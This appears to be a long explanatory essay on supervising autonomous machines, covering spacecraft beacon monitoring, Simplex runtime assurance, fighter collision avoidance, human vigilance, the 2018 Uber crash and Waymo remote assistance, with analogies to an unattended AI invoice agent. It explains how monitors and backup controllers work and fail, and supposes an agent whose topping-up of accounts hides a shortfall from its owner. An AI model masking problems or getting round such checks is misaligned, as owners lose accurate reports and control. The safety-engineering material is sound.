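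For the next phase of the mission, antenna time on the usual schedule would have cost $29,198 every four weeks. DeCoste and colleagues calculated that using tones would cut this to $10,950. Slightly more than half of the saving would come from dropping every other eight-hour session, which the team expected to be possible but hadn't yet tried, and the rest from replacing four-hour weekly checks with half-hour ones. The figures don't include the engineers' time.

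### When the patient is also the doctor

The obvious weakness of the Beacon Monitor is that a spacecraft with faulty judgement may report that it is fine. During the missed engine shutdown, for example, the engine was thrusting normally, so checking temperatures and voltages against limits would probably have produced a nominal tone.

A late redesign made this weakness worse. The spacecraft's fault-protection software was originally going to trigger the tones. About 18 months before launch, the mission decided to redesign the flight software, and the software that triggered the tones ended up separate from fault protection. In *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor*, Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues write that this gave them more freedom to choose which sensors to monitor, but that their own fault detection was much cruder. They recommend fully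 combining the two programs on future missions. That would improve detection, but a fault that the combined software missed would then trigger neither a repair nor a call for help.

Silence can also be ambiguous. The planners of SIRTF, an infrared space telescope, considered a cheaper scheme with only one tone, which the telescope would send if it was in trouble. Listening every two hours would reveal trouble sooner than the normal contacts, which were 12 hours apart. But silence could mean that the telescope was healthy or that it was too badly damaged to transmit. Sherwood and colleagues therefore argue that operators need to know how long it has been since the last tone. For the same reason, an owner shouldn't take a night without messages from the invoice agent as good news, so the agent should also send a message when all is well.

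*A Beacon Monitoring System*, by Swartwout and Kitts, describes a similar design for a small Stanford University satellite called SAPPHIRE. They warn that an emergency signal after months of quiet can lead to stress, poor judgement and errors among the operators who receive it. The operators would also know the spacecraft less well by then, because they would no longer be studying its data every day. This was a prediction, not a finding, but it fits research on human vigilance in other fields. Swartwout and Kitts suggest that the alarm should automatically bring up the relevant emergency plans and technical documents, though they expect this to solve only part of the problem.

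The alarm also has to reach someone. Sherwood and colleagues propose email for routine events, a pager for significant ones and perhaps an automated phone call for emergencies, with a deadline for acknowledging each message. A fully automatic version would go down a list of team members until one answered.

### Safe mode and who may end it

SAPPHIRE's designers gave the satellite a safe state, usually called "safe mode" on spacecraft. If the battery voltage fell too low, the computer would switch off the instruments, clear its stored commands, enter a low-power state and accept orders from only one specially authorised user. A restart would also put it in safe mode, so the satellite would always start up with limited powers. It would stay in safe mode until an operator released it, even if every reading returned to normal. This rule prevents a satellite with an intermittent fault from repeatedly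 resuming work and failing.

Safe mode gives operators only a limited time to respond. Deep Space 1's standby mode turned off the ion engine, and the spacecraft would miss its asteroid if it lost more than a few weeks of thrust. With contact once a week, up to a week of thrust could be lost before anyone found out. The tones could shorten that delay to a few days, which was one of the best arguments for them. The invoice agent's natural safe state is to stop paying anyone, which is harmless overnight but does harm if it lasts a month.

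### From experiment to routine

Later missions used both ideas. New Horizons, which flew past Pluto in 2015, spent about two thirds of the journey in hibernation and sent a tone to Earth once a week. In the 2000s, software on the satellite Earth Observing-1 searched new images for events such as volcanic eruptions and scheduled follow-up pictures by itself. Scientists had decided which kinds of event to look for, but nobody requested the individual pictures. In the terms used for AI agents, the satellite was self-initiating under a standing mandate.

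By 2023 the Deep Space Network was supporting about 40 spacecraft with 14 antennas and publishing its schedule at least eight weeks ahead, so a spacecraft that called for help might have to wait for a free antenna. *A Demand Access System for Deep Space Operations* (Sanchez Net, Richards and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that would reserve some antenna time without assigning it to any mission. A smaller antenna would check each spacecraft in turn for a tone. Software would then assign the reserved time to the spacecraft that needed it, between 30 minutes and two hours before each slot began.

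The spacecraft gets no reply to its request, because the distances make waiting for one impractical. It assumes that the next reserved slot is its own and tries to make contact. If that fails, it keeps its data and tries the following slot, and if that fails too, it sends the request again. Ordinary scheduled contacts continue throughout, though less often. The unattended agent in Joshi's example, whose request for approval waits forever, has none of these fallbacks. An agent that needs an answer from its owner should have a second time to try, something safe to do in between, and a regular check-in that happens whether or not it asks.

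### A language model plans a drive on Mars

In December 2025 JPL used a language model to plan two drives for Perseverance, a rover on Mars. Anthropic's Claude models chose the waypoints, the places where the rover takes up a new set of instructions, using the same images and data as human planners (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*). These included photographs from orbit and measurements of the ground's slope, according to Tech Briefs. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later (Mars Daily, *Perseverance rover completes landmark AI guided trek across Jezero rim*).

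Before sending the drive commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. They could do this because the AI model had finished planning the drive before the rover moved. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so nobody could have corrected a bad turn as it happened.

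The drives involved less initiative than Remote Agent had in 1999. Engineers chose the task, the model planned it on Earth, and people decided whether to send the result. This arrangement is closest to level 3 in the table of Remote Agent's commands. The simulation's accuracy depended on the information in it, and in 1999 one out-of-date file made a spacecraft's planner behave differently from its copy on the ground. Perseverance did not have to follow the plan exactly, and JPL's video of the second drive shows alternative routes that the rover evaluated on the way.

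## Backup controllers and automatic safety monitors, from 1998

Engineers could simulate Perseverance's drives beforehand, but a machine that chooses its actions as it goes must be checked as it runs. In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted monitor checks what the machine is about to do and switches control to a safe backup when the machine nears a limit. The fault protection that could shut down Remote Agent was a rough version of this.

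### A simple controller behind a complex one

In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues described a way to replace control software while the system is running, and demonstrated it on a process used to make computer chips. Their Simplex architecture backs up a complex controller, which performs well but has not been proved safe, with a simple, verified one that performs less well. A decision module checks each command from the complex controller and switches to the simple one if the command could lead to trouble.

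Lui Sha, one of the designers, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item. They also set a time limit and check whether the result is in order. If the fast program fails either test, the slow one sorts the list. The final list is correct whatever faults the fast program has.

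It is easy to check that a list is in order, but often impossible to check that a steering command is the right one. Simplex therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still handle the situation the command would produce. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used rules from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range the secondary one can handle.

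The unverified part can also be a person. Sha mentions hospital patients who control their own morphine pumps, which have to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

### When the backup has to take over

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting from that state, can keep the machine within its limits from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything yet, but not recoverable because no driver or computer could stop it in time.

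Let R be the set of recoverable states, x the present state and u the command from the complex controller. If F(x, u) is the state that a model predicts for the next check, the switching rule is:

carry out u if F(x, u) is in R; otherwise use the backup

A machine that starts in R stays there, because every accepted command leads to another state in R and the backup never takes the machine out of R. This argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof.

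For a robot driving straight at an obstacle, R follows from school physics. If v is its speed, b its braking and t the total delay, it needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/2b

The delay includes the time to read the sensors, run the check, switch controllers and apply the brakes. At 10 m/s, with 5 m/s² of braking and 0.3 seconds of delay, the robot covers 3 metres before the brakes act and 10 metres while stopping. The backup must therefore take over at least 13 metres from the obstacle. At 20 m/s it would need 46 metres.

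Most machines are too complicated for such a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the backup controller from the predicted state, and accept the command if the simulated machine stays within its limits and reaches a condition known to be safe, such as standing still. Hobbs and colleagues note that longer simulations are more sensitive to sensor noise and to errors in the model.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that even the backup controller doesn't need to be proven safe in advance, because checks during operation can replace the proof. The system keeps the last escape route that passed the check, and the machine follows it if the backup can't find a new one. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, although the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

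### What the guarantee depends on

The calculation above depends on an accurate value for the robot's braking. On a wet floor that halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the robot needs 23 metres to stop. If the monitor still intervenes only at 13 metres, the robot hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change a system's behaviour so much that the original Simplex design may no longer work.

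The monitor also needs accurate sensors. If the range-finder reads 2 metres too long, the brakes come on late and the robot hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. A second range-finder helps only if it doesn't fail in the same way. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a safety filter can fail along with the planner if both use the same corrupted camera images or map. The invoice agent has this problem if a fraudster sends it a forged invoice, because a monitor that compares the payment with the invoice will find that the bank details match.

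According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the guarantee also requires the decision module and the safety controller to run in every control cycle, and the original Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three share a computer and the complex controller uses up the computer's memory, the protection may stop too. *Physical AI* (2026) describes two remedies, reserving some of the computer's memory bandwidth or running the safety functions on separate hardware.

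Finally, the system must be able to reach a safe state. A ground robot can usually stop, but an ordinary aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle that it can fly indefinitely without hitting anything. The invoice agent can't reach a safe state once it has sent an irreversible transfer to the wrong account.

Designers must also decide when to return control to the complex controller. If they return it as soon as the danger passes, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out motors and alarms passengers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the backup in control for a minimum time. Other systems wait for a person to reset them, as the satellite SAPPHIRE did in safe mode.

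### Timers, fences and lost radio links

Simpler devices protect many robots and drones, and each covers a different kind of fault.

| Device | How it works | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog timer | Restarts the computer unless the program resets the timer regularly | A crash or an endless loop | A program that resets the timer while doing the wrong thing |
| Liveness signal | One component sends a regular message, and another raises an alarm if it stops | A dead component or a broken connection | A working component that produces bad results |
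| Geofence | Software compares the drone's position with a boundary and makes it turn, stop or land | A drone that strays | Dangerous flying inside the boundary, or a wrong position reading |
| Lost-link procedure | The drone follows stored instructions after a set time without radio contact | A broken radio link | Bad commands over a working link, or an operator who isn't paying attention |

A watchdog timer is more useful if the program can reset it only after completing all its essential tasks. If a separate thread resets it automatically, the rest of the program can stop without triggering it, much as Remote Agent's telemetry looked healthy while its plan had stalled. Hobbs and colleagues suggest combining checks for missing signals with "reasonableness checks", which test whether incoming data falls within a plausible range.

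A geofence needs a margin for the same reason the braking robot does. It also needs a response that suits the risk. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe a German project to deliver cargo by drone over thinly populated areas. If the drone crosses its geofence, the safety system ends the flight so that the drone can't reach a town. This may destroy the drone, but it protects people on the ground.

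Lost-link instructions usually tell a drone to hover, land or fly home, and none of these is always safe. A drone flying straight home may hit a hill, and one landing where it is may come down on a motorway. How long the drone waits before following the instructions also matters, because one that turns back after every half-second dropout will rarely finish a job.

### Collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

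In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for him to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

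Auto GCAS is a form of runtime assurance in which the complex controller is usually a human pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system predicts collisions from navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map. On the F-16 it always responds with the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). Engineers could verify a single manoeuvre beforehand and pilots already knew it from training, though one calculated for each situation might sometimes be better.

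The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, though it seems backwards for a collision avoidance system. Auto GCAS must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or turn the whole system off. The designers therefore accepted that it would sometimes offer no protection.

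In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an automatic recovery would annoy them. The designers measured how much time each pilot had left at that point before a recovery would be too late. They count a recovery by Auto GCAS as nuisance-free if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds left, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 1,000 feet in that time.

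Air Combat Command, which oversees the US Air Force's fighters, reports that tests finished in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. A system with a failure rate of about one in 560 could still produce that result. Hobbs and colleagues put the system's reliability at 98%, so the two figures probably measure different things.

AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved by Auto GCAS between its introduction in 2014 and July 2020. An undated Lockheed Martin page lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. It isn't always clear what counts as a save. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*, the Air Force Safety Center credits the system with three saves on the F-22, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the software sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. The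 unconscious student's case is much clearer because he could not have responded to an alert.

### Too early or too late

One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS thought that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. This problem is worse when emergencies are rare. If a monitor intervened wrongly once in 500 flights and a real collision threatened once in 50,000, pilots would experience 100 false interventions for every real threat. Engineers have also switched off such protection. In 2018, a test car killed a pedestrian while Uber's software was driving, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking.

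A later trigger reduces false interventions but leaves less room for error. If the braking robot's monitor triggered only 10 metres from the obstacle, the robot would still be moving at more than 5 m/s when it reached it. Auto GCAS lets the pilot choose between a normal safety buffer and a smaller one for low flying, which gives less protection. Another solution is to slow the robot down. At 5 m/s, it needs only 4 metres to stop, so it can work much closer to people without triggering the monitor. Alfred's rule of slowing down after a single echo had a similar effect.

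Counting interventions is a poor way to judge a monitor. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions can hide a decline in safety. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends also reporting how much margin remained, how long the response took and whether the recovery worked.

Monitors can also take control gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested such a system, called Guardrails, on a modified F-16. It calculates a safety margin h by simulating a backup manoeuvre, usually a level turn, and then blends the commands:

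command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control, but λ rises to 1 at the limit, where h is 0 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how suddenly control shifts, and the pilot and the backup have equal shares when βh is about 0.7.

In 14 tests in September 2024, pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft inside its geofence and between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The aircraft exceeded its g-limits by fractions of a g because its real controls responded differently from the simplified model. Guardrails also started to intervene fairly far from the floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit. Giving the backup more control would have reduced the bobbing, but Singletary and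 colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some authority. An AI pilot can also fly this aircraft, but human pilots flew all these tests.

### An aircraft standard and monitors for robot software

Aircraft regulators normally expect evidence that software is reliable before it flies, which is hard to produce for a neural network. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), offered drone makers the alternative of showing that runtime assurance keeps the software within safe limits. The title of the second edition of F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), no longer mentions unmanned aircraft.

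Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the second edition, explain its rule on coverage. In every condition where the complex software will operate, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the maker has to add it or prohibit flight in that condition. For example, if a drone's monitor works at up to 30 m/s but its emergency landing works only at up to 20 m/s, the complex software may fly it no faster than 20 m/s. This is a good rule for any unattended agent because it limits what the agent may do to what its backup can handle.

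The monitor and backup must meet the full reliability standard for the job, but the complex software doesn't have to. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) advises against building the monitor into the complex software, because the whole package would then have to meet the full standard. If there are several monitors, they may also require different responses. One design described by Hobbs and colleagues deals with the most critical danger first, so it might cross a geofence to avoid hitting the ground.

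Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of open-source tools that let separate programs exchange messages over named channels. This makes the robots fairly easy to monitor. In runtime verification, an engineer writes a precise rule, and software checks the robot's messages against it as they arrive. A rule might require a speed command of zero within 0.2 seconds of any message reporting an obstacle closer than one metre.

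A monitor that only receives copies of the messages can raise an alarm, but a monitor must sit between the planner and the motors to prevent an action. Even there, it can't stop commands that another program sends directly to the motors. SOTER, a framework for programming robots, goes beyond alarms by combining switching rules with a backup controller, and *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) cites a version of it for ROS. Runtime verification checks only the current run, and only against rules someone has written. The rule above has no effect if an obstacle never appears in the messages.

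### Robots with learned controllers

Simplex suits learned controllers because it doesn't require anyone to understand them. *Learning When to Act* (2026) pairs a controller trained by trial and error with a simple backup formula, which takes over when the predicted value of a critical quantity, such as a tilt angle, crosses a threshold. The threshold has to be low enough that the backup still has force in reserve. If a motor can push with at most 10 newtons and the backup formula calls for 50 newtons per radian of tilt, the motor reaches its limit at 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, so the backup must take over before the tilt reaches that angle.

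The learned controller in this design also chooses how long to wait before its next action. When the backup takes over, the waiting time drops to the minimum. An always-on agent that sets its own wake timer could use the same rule, so it can't postpone its next check just after something has gone wrong.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods and finds that they share a weakness. They allow or block the main controller's plan based on what the backup could do. Suppose a drone plans to fly quickly through a gap and then climb over a wall, and its backup is to brake and hover. The filter will block the plan if the drone couldn't stop before the wall, even though the climb would be safe. A better backup would therefore make the drone more capable as well as safer.

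Robots that learn from camera images pose another difficulty because the filter may have only a compressed description of the scene. If two scenes produce the same description and the backup can handle only one of them, a safe filter has to block the action in both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies how cautious such filters are.

Learning also weakens one of Simplex's original attractions, that engineers could replace the complex controller freely. They still can if the monitor relies on physics, as in the braking example, but a monitor trained on recordings of the old controller may miss the new one's failures. *Who Improves the Robot?* therefore calls for engineers to recheck detection errors, response delays and the ability to recover whenever they change the controller, the monitor or the backup.

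## People supervising machines that rarely need them, from control rooms to driverless cars

An automatic monitor catches only the faults that someone has written a rule for. Designers usually leave the rest to a person, who may be in a control room, behind a steering wheel or at a desk on another continent. The machine rarely needs help, which makes that person's job harder rather than easier.

### Watching for something rare

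During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. *Workload Transition* reports that the observers were well trained and plainly motivated, yet missed more and more blips as the watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tried to find the best length for a shift, as Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*.

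In Mackworth's "Clock Test", a six-inch pointer moved round a blank dial in small steps, one a second. Twelve times each half hour, among about 1,800 ordinary steps, it jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to report the jump. Participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and between 26% and 28% in each of the other three, so most of the decline in performance came early.

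Psychologists later separated two possible causes of watchers missing more signals over time. A watcher may get worse at telling a signal from its absence, or may become more reluctant to report one. If only reluctance has increased, false alarms should fall along with correct reports. The difference matters for designing shifts, because shorter watches help a tired observer, while one who has stopped expecting signals may do better with regular test signals.

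Most supervisors also get fewer than twenty-four signals an hour. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman gave people an automated system that failed only once, and found that they were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in the session.

### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, listed ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. In simplified form:

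| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing until the person has decided what to do |
| 2 | Helps to list the options |
| 3 | Suggests an option |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out |
| 5 | Carries out its chosen action if the person approves |
| 6 | Tells the person in time to stop the action, then carries it out |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
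| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it judges that the person should know |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it |

At level 5 the system waits for the person to answer before it acts, but at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects, so silence counts as consent. If the invoice agent sends a message at 3 a.m. saying it will make a payment at 4 a.m., and the owner sleeps through it, the payment goes ahead even though the owner has not really agreed to it.

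Only level 10 clearly includes initiative. The other levels mix how much the computer does with how much it reports. The scale also describes a single decision better than a whole machine. For example, a driverless car may brake for a cyclist on its own but wait for approval before crossing a junction.

### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand well and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate. The operator then has little to do for weeks, until there is an emergency that the machine can't handle.

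By that time the operator may be out of practice. Someone who has controlled a plant by hand for years knows how it responds, but this knowledge fades with disuse. Bainbridge pointed out that early automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation would not have. Similarly, a successor who has only ever watched the agent pay the firm's bills may miss something odd in a supplier's bank details that the present owner, after ten years of paying bills, might notice.

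Anyone taking over also needs to know the current state of the system, and working that out takes time. An automatic controller can make it harder by hiding a fault. If a tank leaks, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further, and the level looks normal until the valve can't open any more. The invoice agent could similarly hide a shortfall by topping up the firm's current account from its savings each week. The owner would see a healthy balance until the savings ran out.

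Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get so little practice. Simulators help, but they can only cover faults that someone has thought of.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from a computer program, which then failed. Those who had worked with full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure. The loss was smaller when people had kept some part in the decision, which suggests that passively receiving answers caused the problem.

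A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when it failed. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. But Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for this trade-off among professional operators in a nuclear plant simulator and reported in 2020 that they hadn't found it. Trained crews doing complex work may stay more aware of what is happening than volunteers in a laboratory.

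### How many robots one person can handle

If a machine needs attention only now and then, one person could look after several. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, worked out how many. A robot's neglect time is how long it can work before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it going again. The number of robots one person can run, called fan-out, is

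fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can handle ten robots (a fan-out of 9/1 + 1 = 10), because the person can help the other nine while the first is working.

This assumes that the robots need help in turn. If the times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing calculation gives a worse result. With ten robots, each waits about two minutes on average for its one minute of help, and only about 7.5 are working at any moment instead of nine. With five robots, the average wait drops to about half a minute, but the person has nothing to do for roughly half the time. If all ten robots stop at once, the last one waits nine minutes even if the person never pauses.

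Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Goodrich note that a person has to remember what each robot was doing, which gets harder as robots are added. If remembering adds a minute, fan-out falls to 9/2 + 1 = 5.5. Much of this effort is thinking, which nobody can time directly, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured how many robots people kept going and used the equation to calculate the effort.

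A long neglect time can also be misleading. Olsen and Goodrich observe that slowing a robot down lengthens the time until it gets stuck, without making it better at its job. A robot heading quickly towards its target may also look effective while driving into a dead end. The owner of the invoice agent can safely neglect it only until the first payment that would be both wrong and irreversible, which might be the next one, so falling performance is the wrong thing to measure.

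### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and its technical reports give this sequence:

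| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle, later as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds a warning and begins to slow the car |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer left |
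| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a deliberate delay that took up most of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they made the software hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. A car at 40 mph travels about 59 feet in that time. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

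Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, so the operator was the main protection in cases the software couldn't handle. The operator was streaming a television show, and the NTSB judged that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least hit her at a lower speed.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system because it usually works. This differs from the slow decline that Mackworth measured, because the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes and the operator, unlike Mackworth's participants, was looking away.

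The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the car and the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had removed the second operator from each car, and managers rarely reviewed video from the camera pointed at the remaining one. After the crash, Uber made sensible changes that didn't depend on finding operators with more willpower. It brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made the factory-fitted braking available again.

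### Advice without driving

Driverless taxis and trucks now have nobody on board whose job is to watch the road. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people help their vehicles from a distance. Most described remote assistance, in which a person gives the vehicle information or advice but the software does all the driving. Aurora's specialists, for example, cannot steer, brake or accelerate its trucks, as Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

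A typical request for help at Motional, a robotaxi company, begins when a car meets something unusual, such as odd traffic controls at a pick-up point. The car stops and sends a remote human agent a description of the situation with a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another path. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if its software finds the manoeuvre safe.

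Tesla is the main exception. It told Markey in a letter that, as a last resort, an operator can take control of a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

If no one answers, the vehicle is supposed to reach a safe state, usually by pulling over. The industry calls this state a minimal risk condition. Aurora requires that a missing reply never affect a truck's safety, and its truck would leave the freeway by itself.

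According to the letters, May Mobility's agents take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks. People couldn't watch a dial reliably for 12 hours, but answering occasional questions is a different job, so Mackworth's results alone don't show that Aurora's shifts are too long. Waymo trains its agents on recordings of real events and makes them requalify every six months, which partly addresses Bainbridge's concern about fading skills.

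People still do the hardest work. A specialist team at Waymo handles collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### Seventy people and three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress's *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

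With all 3,000 cars on the road, each could take up at most 1.4 minutes of an agent's time per hour. We can't tell how close Waymo comes to this limit. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often people intervene. Waymo argues that a raw count would mean little, since its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. That is a fair objection, but Waymo could easily address it by publishing both the total number of requests and the number resolved before an agent replies.

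Markey's office also compared transmission delays, which ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds on average, and found no federal standard for them. Such delays matter a great deal when someone is steering remotely. When the person is only giving advice, the delays matter less than the time it takes to read the question, and much less than the time the question may wait in a queue.

### The San Francisco blackout

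On 20 December 2025 a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the requests backed up, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply.

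Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that the first signals failed around noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for hours. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog.

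By a rough calculation, if 800 cars each send a question at once and 70 agents spend 30 seconds on each, the last car in such a queue waits about six minutes for an answer. By then the first cars have reached the next dark signal and asked again. One agent can cover 43 cars only because cars usually need help at different times.

The cars were a hazard while they waited. A car stopped in a junction may be safe for its passengers but can block an ambulance. Waymo's representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS points out that freeing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

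Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's remedies fit that view. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an alert, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out so that the cars there send fewer requests. One human decision can replace hundreds of separate answers. A company running thousands of invoice agents could use the same approach when a bank's website fails, instead of having every agent alert its owner.

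Companies can also reduce the number of machines in service before they all need help. Zoox makes fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are too busy. Waymo cut its fleet before a storm in November 2026 and paused its Bay Area service when streets flooded, though one car still blocked a junction and another was disabled, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

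### Approving, watching and answering

"Human oversight" can refer to three quite different jobs.

| Job | What the machine does without the person | What it demands of the person | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Waits | Time for every action, and knowledge of each case | Requests pile up, or approval becomes a habit |
| Watching with power to intervene | Carries on | Constant attention, and enough warning to act | Attention lapses, or the warning comes too late |
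| Answering when called | Carries on until unsure, then waits or makes itself safe | Being available, and grasping an unfamiliar situation quickly | Calls arrive together, the answer is wrong, or the machine never calls |

Uber's operator had the job of watching, which suits people least when a machine is nearly reliable. Having a person approve every decision keeps them involved, but it removes most of the benefit of a machine that works at night. People's time is better used when they respond only when called, and both Deep Space 1's radio tones and remote assistance depend on this arrangement.

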